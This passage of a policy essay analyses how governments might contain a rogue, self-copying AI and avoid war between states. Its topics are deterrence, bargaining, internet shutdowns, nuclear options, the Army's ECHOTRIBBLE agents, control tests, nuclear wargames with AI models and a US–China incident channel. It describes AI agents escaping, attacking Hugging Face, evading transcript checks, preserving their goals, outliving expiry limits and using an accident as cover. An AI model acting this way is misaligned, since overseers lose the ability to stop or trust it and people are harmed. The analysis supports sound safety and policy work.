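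AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that maintaining the arrangement would still require the rivals to communicate, watch each other's projects, develop ways to sabotage them, and build data centres in remote areas where an attack would not kill civilians. The article argues that they probably could not observe enough. Satellite photographs can show a building and its power lines, but not whether researchers inside have found a better way to train a model.

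MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, adds in *Refining MAIM* that the plan sets no clear line that a state must not cross. It also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival much progress. A state that thinks it is about to lose everything may gamble anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies and governments may protect their projects so well against hacking and sabotage that only missiles remain as a threat, which it calls a "dangerously unstable situation". Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

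Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would be likely to threaten sabotage even if no one endorsed the idea, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. MIRI accepts that states will act, so the disagreement is mostly about whether their fear of one another would lead to restraint or a badly timed attack. The evidence so far favors the critics, because deterrence requires each side to know what would provoke the other, and no two governments have agreed on that for AI.

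MAIM is not a plan for dealing with a rogue AI that has already escaped. Deterrence works on leaders who can still decide to stop. After an escape, the government whose laboratory built the system may want it stopped as much as anyone, and threatening that government achieves nothing. The targets also differ, because a rival's project is in a few large buildings that an intelligence service can study for years, while the copies of an escaped system may be anywhere.

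While a rogue system is still on its developer's machines, a foreign agency that had prepared to sabotage its data centre could, in principle, help shut the system down. But preparing for sabotage could also make an accident more likely or harder to contain. An attack might damage the monitoring that keeps an agent confined. Fear of attack would also encourage governments to hide and disperse their data centres, and a government that expected to be bombed might keep quiet about a loss of control when it most needed help.

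### Whether anyone could bargain with the system

RAND's players wanted to know the rogue agents' motives, which might have shown what the agents would do next or what they would accept. Vermeer's study does not cover deterring, coercing or persuading an AI, although he thinks these methods are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. Diplomats have no experience with an AI as an international actor, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that RAND told US lawmakers to consider how to respond if one became "an independent actor on the global stage".

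Sometimes a government might only need to correct an AI system's mistaken belief, rather than bargain with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a check on their transcripts that OpenAI wasn't running. If someone had convinced them that there was no such check, many might have had no reason to continue. But they were already worried about impostors, so they might have thought the message was a trick.

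*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical system that is about as capable as a person and wants to preserve its goals. Designing a more capable successor would be risky for it, because the successor might not share those goals, so it flees instead. The post suggests that societies could use kill switches as leverage over the system. It would have to believe the threat, and also that people would not use the switches if it cooperated.

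In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that, because both sides lose something by fighting, there is usually a settlement they would both prefer, but they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. Suppose a government and a rogue AI are fighting over computing resources worth 100 to either of them. The AI has a 30% chance of winning them all and the government 70%, but whoever wins, the AI would lose 10 from the fighting itself and the government 20. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 30 − 10 = 20 and the government with 70 − 20 = 50, so both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 50 and the government the rest.

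Now suppose that in a month the AI will have spread so far that its chance of winning is 80%. It could then expect 70 from fighting, so it would break any deal that gave it less. The government would not concede 70 today, because that would leave it with 30 and it can expect to keep 50 by fighting. A lasting agreement is therefore possible only if something stops the AI from spreading. A government that negotiated instead of containing the AI would probably get a worse deal every week.

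Containment creates the opposite risk for the AI, which could give up most of its copies and then have the government delete the rest. The government could offer to keep one copy in storage at little expense, but the AI would need a reason to think that later governments would honour the offer.

It is also unclear who would be making the promise. Thousands of copies may have no leader, and a copy that agreed to stop could not bind the others. A cryptographic signature could prove that a message came from a holder of a particular key, but every copy might hold the same key. Other governments would have to accept the terms too, since an AI would get little protection from an American promise if China went on deleting it. Messages from the system would still be worth reading, because they could reveal its goals or location even if no deal followed.

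### Comparing the options

The times below are rough, and most assume that responders have already identified their targets.

| Option | Reach | Speed | Can responders undo it? | Consent needed from other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Strong fields over about 100,000 km² per weapon | Under an hour for the first, then gaps of unknown length | No | None to launch, but nuclear powers would have to believe the explanation |
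| Withdrawing internet routes | Nearly the whole internet | Minutes, once the carriers agree | Yes, with delays | Countries where the largest carriers are based |
| Shutting down root DNS servers | Worldwide, but mainly affects people | About a day | Yes | At least Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Main routes between regions | Days or longer | Slowly, if crews cut the cables | Most countries with major exchanges |
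| Digital vermin or hunter/killer AI | Any machine the software can enter | Unknown, as neither exists | Only if the off switch works | None technically |
| Cyber operations abroad | Machines with known addresses | Weeks to prepare, then minutes | Often, from backups | The host's, unless the state acts without it |
| Disabling drones and robots | A kilometre or so by microwave weapon, or a whole fleet through its maker | Seconds to hours | Yes for a stop command, often no for a weapon | None at home |
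| Strike on a data centre | One site | Hours to days | No | The host's, unless the state attacks it |
| Bargaining | Copies that accept and keep the deal | Unknown | Yes, if the AI hasn't used the time to spread | Every state that could break the terms |

Vermeer suggests combining his three options. Responders might first release AI tools to hunt the rogue system, then restrict the internet, and use nuclear explosions only if everything else failed. The order matters because tools released after an internet shutdown could not reach most of their targets. Shutting down the internet too early would also cut operators off from the tools just when they needed to supervise them.

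He is not confident that even the combination would work. Because quick action by one country is so unlikely to succeed, he recommends that governments plan together in advance, so that many local and national responses could replace one drastic global one. If each country had agreed to act on a verified list of infected machines, owners and police could disconnect most of them using ordinary domestic measures. Governments would then have to consider force only against machines that were in countries that refused to act, or that nobody could reach to switch off.

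## How the response could start a war between states

A government might launch missiles, break into foreign servers or cut another country's internet links to stop a rogue AI, all of which it might also do at the start of a war. Rival governments would see these actions without knowing the reason for them. This could cause unintended escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. No AI system is known to have caused a military crisis between states, so the routes to war described here are hypothetical, but most of them involve mistakes that governments have made before.

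### An attack blamed on a rival

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory, hijacks servers in China and uses them to attack India's power grid. Indian investigators trace the attack to the Chinese servers. Soldiers from the two countries are in a standoff on their Himalayan border, so China seems to have a motive. The Chinese government truthfully denies responsibility, but a guilty government would deny it too. India retaliates by disabling a Chinese power company. China knows it did nothing, so it sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and strikes back.

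By then the two countries really are attacking each other. Indian investigators who look for signs of Chinese hostility will find them, which will seem to confirm the mistaken belief that China was to blame from the start. Proof that an AI agent carried out the first attack might not end the conflict, because each government would still be held responsible for what it had done since.

India has already had to judge whether a blackout during a standoff with China was an attack. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash in June 2020, and that October much of Mumbai lost power. The security company Recorded Future later reported that a group linked to China had put malware in Indian power companies' networks, though it could not connect the malware to the blackout. A minister in the state government spoke of sabotage, while the national power minister blamed human error. India did not retaliate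 militarily. Its officials could argue about the cause for months because the power had come back within a day.

Threats of retaliation do little to prevent this kind of mistake. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that attacks on AI projects through hacking and sabotage can stay covert, which weakens deterrence because the victim may not know whom to punish. If the attacker is a rogue agent, the victim may also punish someone innocent. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise regarded a Chinese cyberattack as an act of war, so blaming the wrong party could have led to a response well beyond sanctions.

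### Containment that looks like an attack

A government could also start a conflict after correctly identifying the rogue AI. Suppose the United States finds copies of it in a Russian data centre and breaks in to delete them. The American operators need administrator access, which would also let them steal files or destroy the machines. Russian defenders notice the intrusion but can't tell what the intruders will do next. They search their other networks, find older American break-ins and conclude that a large operation is under way. Russia then attacks American networks while it still can.

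A state that enters a rival's network to protect itself looks just like one preparing to attack, a problem the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the "cybersecurity dilemma". The United States could warn Russia first, but a list of infected machines might reveal how it knew about them. If it knew because American spies were already inside the data centre, the agencies responsible would probably object to sending the list.

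Deleting a copy of the AI is especially risky if it is on a network that serves the armed forces. Many communications and early-warning systems support both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem that the nuclear expert James Acton calls entanglement. The copy might be using such a network only for its computing power, but Russian commanders who found American intruders there would have to consider whether the United States was trying to cut them off from their nuclear weapons.

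Cutting a country's internet links could cause similar alarm. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before it invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. A government that suddenly lost its links during an AI emergency could reasonably wonder whether an invasion would follow.

### A high-altitude explosion mistaken for a first strike

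Vermeer's nuclear option would be the hardest to explain to a rival. Early-warning satellites would detect the heat of the missiles' engines within a minute or so, and radar would then track them, but neither can show whether a warhead will explode 60 kilometres up or hit a missile silo. Military planners have long expected a nuclear first strike to begin with high-altitude explosions, because their electromagnetic pulse could disable the victim's radar and communications. The first explosion would therefore look like the start of such a strike. It might also destroy the equipment the rival needed to check that no other missiles were coming, and leave its president only minutes to decide whether to launch.

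On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists alarmed Russia by launching a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar operators. They saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine, perhaps intended to blind Russian radar with a high-altitude explosion. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and took several minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. But a single unarmed rocket caused this alarm at a time of good relations, and Vermeer's plan might require 150 nuclear explosions.

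James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and vary how it delivers its weapons. Leaders who believe this can be more patient, since they could still retaliate after an attack. Mueller answers that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not it is true, and that during an AI emergency they might decide they could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

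### Flash war

Each of these mistakes takes at least a few minutes, which gives people a chance to recognise it. But in his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war". Automated systems on opposing sides, he argues, could react to each other in unexpected ways and escalate a conflict before their commanders understood what was happening.

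He draws the comparison from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. The program sold faster when trading volume rose. High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% from the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the slide, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

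Nobody had planned the crash, and each program was following its instructions. Scharre fears that opposing militaries' systems could interact in the same way, and that the problem would be even harder to discover beforehand because each military keeps its software secret. Both militaries would also have a reason to let their systems act quickly, since the slower side might lose. An exchange can halt trading and cancel recent trades, but no authority can pause a war or undo its attacks.

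A flash war requires responses that escalate and moves too fast for people to intervene. As a simple model, suppose each side's system responds to every move with one that is r times as strong. After n moves, the exchange is rⁿ times as intense as at the start. If r is 1.5, ten moves make it nearly 58 times as intense, whereas if r is 0.8, they reduce it to about a tenth. Speed affects only whether people can intervene. At five seconds a move, ten moves take 50 seconds, barely enough time for an officer to reach a minister by phone.

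The comparison with the stock market is weakest for r. Trading programs exist to trade with one another, but most cyber defences act only on their own networks. The US Army is buying AI agents under Project Griffin to detect malicious activity on its networks and respond without waiting for a person, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. If such systems respond by blocking traffic and isolating machines, two of them could keep blocking each other without damaging anything. The danger begins when a defence is allowed to strike back at the apparent source of an attack, which could be a system that a rogue agent has hijacked.

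Most military forces are also too slow for a flash war, because ships and troops need hours or days to move and a cyberattack on a well-protected target can take weeks to prepare. The argument applies mainly to air and missile defences and to cyber weapons already in place. However, Scharre's comparison with the 2010 flash crash understates the danger in another respect, because deaths cannot be reversed the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades. A rogue AI could also keep attacking both sides after they had agreed to pause.

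### A government that hides its own failure

Suppose a military sends an AI agent into an enemy's air defences, and the agent spreads to a hospital network in a third country. The officers responsible find out first. Admitting it would reveal a secret weapon and probably make their government legally responsible for the damage, so they say nothing and try to remove the agent themselves, which means breaking into the hospital network again. The third country finds both the agent and the people removing it, and concludes that this was a deliberate operation followed by an attempt to destroy the evidence. When the government later says it was an accident, it has to contradict its earlier denials.

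This kind of cover story has failed before. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, the United States claimed that the plane had been studying the weather. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month. Spying was routine by then, but the lie made it much harder for the two leaders to treat the flight that way.

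Concealing a failure makes sense for a government only if nobody is likely to find out, and discovery becomes more likely every day that an agent keeps copying itself. The government could admit the failure more easily if it had an incident channel, a line for states to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It might still prefer to wait and hope that nobody notices, particularly if only a few officers knew.

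### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's programme for self-copying offensive agents, shows how a state could end up in this position. Its official name is the Agentic C2 Framework Tool. According to Help Net Security, documents for contractors define neutralising a target as disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it. In one scenario the Army showed to vendors, someone loads the software onto a laptop. It then finds other targets on the same network on its own and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what it attacks and where.

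The programme is at an early stage. The Army assessed 65 proposals at an event on 6–8 October 2026 and narrowed them to five, according to *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* in Tom's Hardware. A few days later, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that a human was in the loop for all of its AI agents' work at the time, but that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved themselves. ECHOTRIBBLE already goes further than the command's practice at that time by requiring that human oversight be minimal.

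The agent's most likely failure might be to reach the correct target by a harmful route. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asks whether the agent would take down an American water utility to reach a control system that an enemy had hidden there. If the utility were in a neutral country, that country would see an American weapon cut off its water. William Marcellino, a RAND scientist, compares the agents with young Marines, whom commanders trust with weapons partly because they know enough about the world to recognise when not to use them. He thinks publicly available AI lacks this knowledge.

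States will still be tempted to use fully autonomous cyber operations, which Just Security argues would be extraordinarily valuable to them. An agent that doesn't need to contact its operators can work on networks with no internet connection, and it gives defenders fewer messages to intercept.

### Whether commanders could stop it in time

The Eurasia Review op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a test for such weapons. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's actions outside its authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. If they can't, they have lost control of that operation, whatever the system was trying to do. The order to stop must also reach every process the system has delegated work to. In the op-ed's hypothetical example, a logistics system confirms on screen that it has been suspended while a subordinate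 agent continues to redirect shipments.

To pass the test, a commander must detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the order and confirm that it worked before the agent causes unacceptable harm. If an agent will disable a hospital's systems 20 minutes after entering its network, and these steps take 10, 15, 5 and 5 minutes, the total is 35 minutes and the commander fails. Even an instant decision would not be enough, because the other three steps take 20 minutes. Average times can also mislead, since a system that usually stops in ten minutes but occasionally takes an hour would sometimes miss the deadline.

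An agent built to report back as little as possible would struggle to pass. Its operators might not learn that it had entered the hospital, and an order to stop could not reach it until it next made contact. For cases like this, the op-ed proposes setting limits in advance and enforcing them with mechanisms that the AI can't rewrite or bypass. The Army could, for instance, give the agent a list of permitted networks, a maximum number of copies and an expiry time. But if each new copy started its own 24-hour countdown, the agent could survive indefinitely by copying itself once a day.

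Limits on an agent are harder to enforce on an enemy's computers, where the Army controls none of the hardware. The agent might be able to change a limit stored in its own software. The Army could encrypt part of the software so that it stopped working without a new key each day, but defenders might notice the agent making contact to get the key. A commander may therefore have to choose between an agent that is hard to detect and one that is easy to stop.

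The best precedent for limits set in advance is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It was programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 150 countries, far more than its makers can have wanted, but its destructive code ran only where it found equipment set up like Iran's. The limits on damage therefore worked much better than the limits on spread. Stuxnet was fixed code, though, and could not begin treating other kinds of machines as obstacles to its task.

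Under the op-ed's test, operators who lack independent records of what an agent is doing should treat control as unverified and reduce the agent's permissions, even without evidence that it has done anything wrong. The principle has wide formal support. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed a non-binding US-led declaration that calls for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate military AI that shows unintended behaviour. Eurasia Review argues that contractors should demonstrate this ability under stress, for example when an operator withdraws permission halfway through a task.

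### AI models as national leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also studied escalation by running simulations in which AI models controlled imaginary countries. They tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and some escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones. Violent or nuclear actions were rare, but occurred with most of the models.

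In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

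Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 in which it reached each level. (Tactical weapons are for use against forces on or near the battlefield, and strategic ones are for use against the enemy's homeland.)

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
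| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. These accidents are the part of the design most relevant to a rogue AI, because a government whose own agent had exceeded its orders would be in the same position. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some models tried to take advantage of them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Both of GPT-5.2's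 full nuclear wars were accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation escalated both choices to full nuclear war. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

Deadlines also seemed to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying if officials rely on a model's advice while trying to catch a rogue AI before it spreads, because they would also face a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

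The games are a poor guide to what human leaders would do. The models competed for territory in a game that always produced a winner, and in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again. Real leaders have to live in the country they are defending. No people played the same games for comparison. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He sees the games as a way to learn where models reason like people and where they don't. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise does not present its experiments as a direct mirror of human decision-makers or states.

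The results may be fragile even as evidence about AI models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Its own tests, which put the models in charge of real countries, therefore repeat each scenario and shuffle the order of the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English, and it found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A government that uses AI advisers should be wary of a system whose advice on nuclear war depends on the language of the question. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how a government without AI advisers would act.

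### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

States have usually not gone to war over cyberattacks, which is the best evidence against all these routes. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 111 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, most of them minor. Only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyberattacks against each other.

Serious attacks have also passed without a military response. Iran did not retaliate with military force for Stuxnet, although hackers linked to Iran later wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and disrupted the websites of American banks. In June 2017, the Russian military released NotPetya, a worm disguised as ransomware, against Ukraine. It spread around the world, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. It is probably the closest precedent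 for a state weapon spreading far beyond its target. The United States and Britain took eight months to blame Russia publicly, and the United States then imposed sanctions.

Cyberattacks can replace more violent responses. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The public seems to accept such restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects.

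One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. If rogue agents attacked during a war or a tense standoff, officials might be less patient than the overall record suggests.

The attackers' restraint may also partly explain the record. A state that wants to hurt a rival without starting a war chooses a target and a level of damage that it expects the rival to tolerate, and it can stop when the rival protests. An agent that nobody instructed makes no such calculation and may continue after every warning. But it might also attack many countries at once, including the one that everybody suspects, which would make it harder to believe that the suspected country had launched the attack deliberately.

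A long record of cyberattacks without war does not rule out a small risk of war from each attack. If 100 serious cyberattacks had passed without a war, the risk could still be as high as about 3% per attack, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance that none of the 100 started one. A rogue system that caused 50 such attacks in a month would then have a 78% chance of starting a war. If the risk were 0.5% per attack, the chance would be 22%. This calculation treats the attacks as independent, which they would not be. Once governments agreed that a rogue AI was responsible, each further attack would be much less likely to start a war, so most of the danger would come before they agreed.

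## Warning and reassuring other governments

When an AI system from one country attacks another country, the first country's government may be able to prevent a mistaken war by quickly admitting that the system came from its country. It can question the developer, search its own agencies' records and ask for help with machines it can't reach. But it also has to persuade a rival that it did not order the attack, which is difficult because a government that had ordered it would deny it too.

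### What the message has to contain

A warning should cover what has happened, whether anyone in the government ordered it, what the government is doing about it, and what help it wants. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that an agent from an American laboratory entered a port operator's network in Ningbo at about 3 a.m., and that US agencies have found no order for this. It might add that the laboratory has stopped the model on its own machines, but that a copy may still be running at 14 listed addresses. It might then ask China to disconnect the machines at those addresses without wiping them and to share their logs.

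Chinese technicians could check much of this within hours by examining the 14 machines, but not whether an American official had given an order.

A government will rarely know all of this at the start. OpenAI spent about four weeks checking the facts before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. That was too slow a warning for a friendly government, and would be far too slow for a rival whose ports were failing. A government can send an early message, mark each statement in it as confirmed or suspected, and promise an update at a fixed time.

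The government should be most careful about denying involvement. On 17 July, OpenAI would probably have honestly denied attacking Hugging Face. If a government had passed on that denial and withdrawn it three days later, its next denial would have been harder to believe. The government would do better to list which agencies have searched their records and found no order, and which have yet to reply.

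### Why a denial is hard to believe

A bare denial is almost worthless as evidence. If an innocent government would always deny an attack and a guilty one would deny it 99% of the time, hearing a denial lowers a 50% probability of guilt to 49.7%.

India had to deny that it had attacked Pakistan deliberately after it accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into the country on 9 March 2022. The missile killed nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days and then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked why India had not warned it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which India never agreed to. India held its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers that August. Pakistan did not retaliate, but India had only one missile to explain. An AI agent might keep attacking while the governments involved argued about whether the attack was an accident.

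A government can support its denial with better evidence, most of which would reveal something it would rather keep secret:

| Evidence | How it supports the denial | Why a rival might doubt it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's network logs | They can be compared with the victim's | The developer could have edited them | Reveals internal systems and their weaknesses |
| The agent's transcripts | They show its instructions and reasoning | The order might have come another way | Reveals methods of attack and perhaps customers' data |
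| A joint investigation | The rival's experts choose what to examine | The host could hide some records | Lets foreign specialists into a leading laboratory |
| Shutting down the country's own models | A guilty government might not want to stop | A secret copy could still be running | Reveals little, but loses revenue and tools for cyber defence |

The closest example of an outside investigation came when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research read its agents' transcripts. The two groups published their findings on 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI identified the agents as its own. A government under attack might not wait that long. China would also want its own experts to take part, and the United States would be reluctant to show them how an American model breaks into networks.

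A government would give away even more by sharing a military agent's transcripts, because they would disclose information about a weapon. It would also have more to prove, since it had built the agent to attack somebody.

A shutdown that harms the government ordering it can convince rivals, without disclosing secrets, that the government isn't behind an AI's attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 by switching off its country's leading models, but would avoid a loss of 30 from retaliation if rivals believed it. An innocent government would accept that trade. A guilty government would also have to give up an operation it valued at 40, so it would refuse, because it would lose 50 to avoid losing 30. But if it had already taken most of what it wanted and valued the rest of the operation at only 5, it would lose just 15 and would shut the models down too. A shutdown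 is therefore more convincing early in an attack. Rivals can see a public model go offline, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, but they can't see whether an intelligence agency has kept a copy running.

Developers could also make their logs more credible before any incident. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. A developer could send a hash of each record to a neutral body every day. If it later disclosed some records to a rival government and kept the rest secret, the rival could recalculate the hashes of the disclosed records and compare them with the neutral body's to confirm that nobody had altered those records since.

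This does not prove that the records were true or complete when written. A state planning an attack could write false ones, but it would have to do so as the attack happened, without knowing what the victim's logs would show.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, calls the gap of more than two years in official talks remarkable. Trump and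 Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. He described it as covering "national security-related" incidents, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

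The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are very similar. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's term for AI, while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents". Both also announced a broader dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by" November in the American statement and "in" November in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) likewise lists the dialogue and the channel as separate agreements. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

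A week later, Bessent still described the alert process as something he planned to propose, and he thought Beijing would agree to it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The September statements therefore probably recorded a plan to build a channel whose working rules did not yet exist. Bessent also said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials were to settle the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according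 to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

There is no public sign that the channel opened. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day, Trump said they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

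Bessent announced a different result, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. If both governments kept such a promise, a claim that an AI had attacked without orders would be a little easier to believe. However, a government that had ordered an attack could also cite the promise to deny responsibility.

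### What counts as an incident, and who answers

The public statements leave most of the practical questions open:

| Question | What the governments have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | They agreed in September to set one up | When it will open |
| What is an incident? | Bessent has called the incidents "serious" and related to national security | Where the threshold lies, and whether it covers private companies' agents |
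| Who answers? | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks | Which agencies will staff it, and whether they will do so at night |
| How soon must a government warn? | Nothing | Whether there is any deadline |
| What must it share? | Nothing | Whether the other side may see logs or ask questions |

The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. A definition limited to attacks by one country's AI on the other country would miss cases such as the one Bessent described to Brown, in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The model and the victim were both Chinese, but the data went to an American company, so China would have needed a warning from the United States.

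A definition that depends on the cause would be even less useful, because the cause is often the last thing investigators establish. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon. For AI, the governments could use two levels of warning. Technical staff would exchange reports of any agent that had entered the other country's networks without permission, and would alert senior officials only if it was still active or had reached a vital service. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have called for only a technical report. It did little damage, but the same intrusion into a Chinese ministry could easily have looked like American spying.

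The people staffing the channel must understand a list of infected computers' addresses and be able to get someone to act on it. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent and He both deal mainly with economic policy. They can negotiate a channel, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to receiving technical warnings in the middle of the night.

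The Geneva talks suffered from a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that their aims also differed, with China seeing the talks partly as a way to stabilise the relationship and the United States seeing them as a way to manage specific risks.

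A government that calls another sometimes gets no answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided on 1 April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials may need instructions from above before they can say anything in a crisis. They may also show displeasure by refusing a call, and disputes about chips or Taiwan often give them reason to. The American and Chinese governments could agree that technical staff must acknowledge every alert, even when ministers are not speaking to each other.

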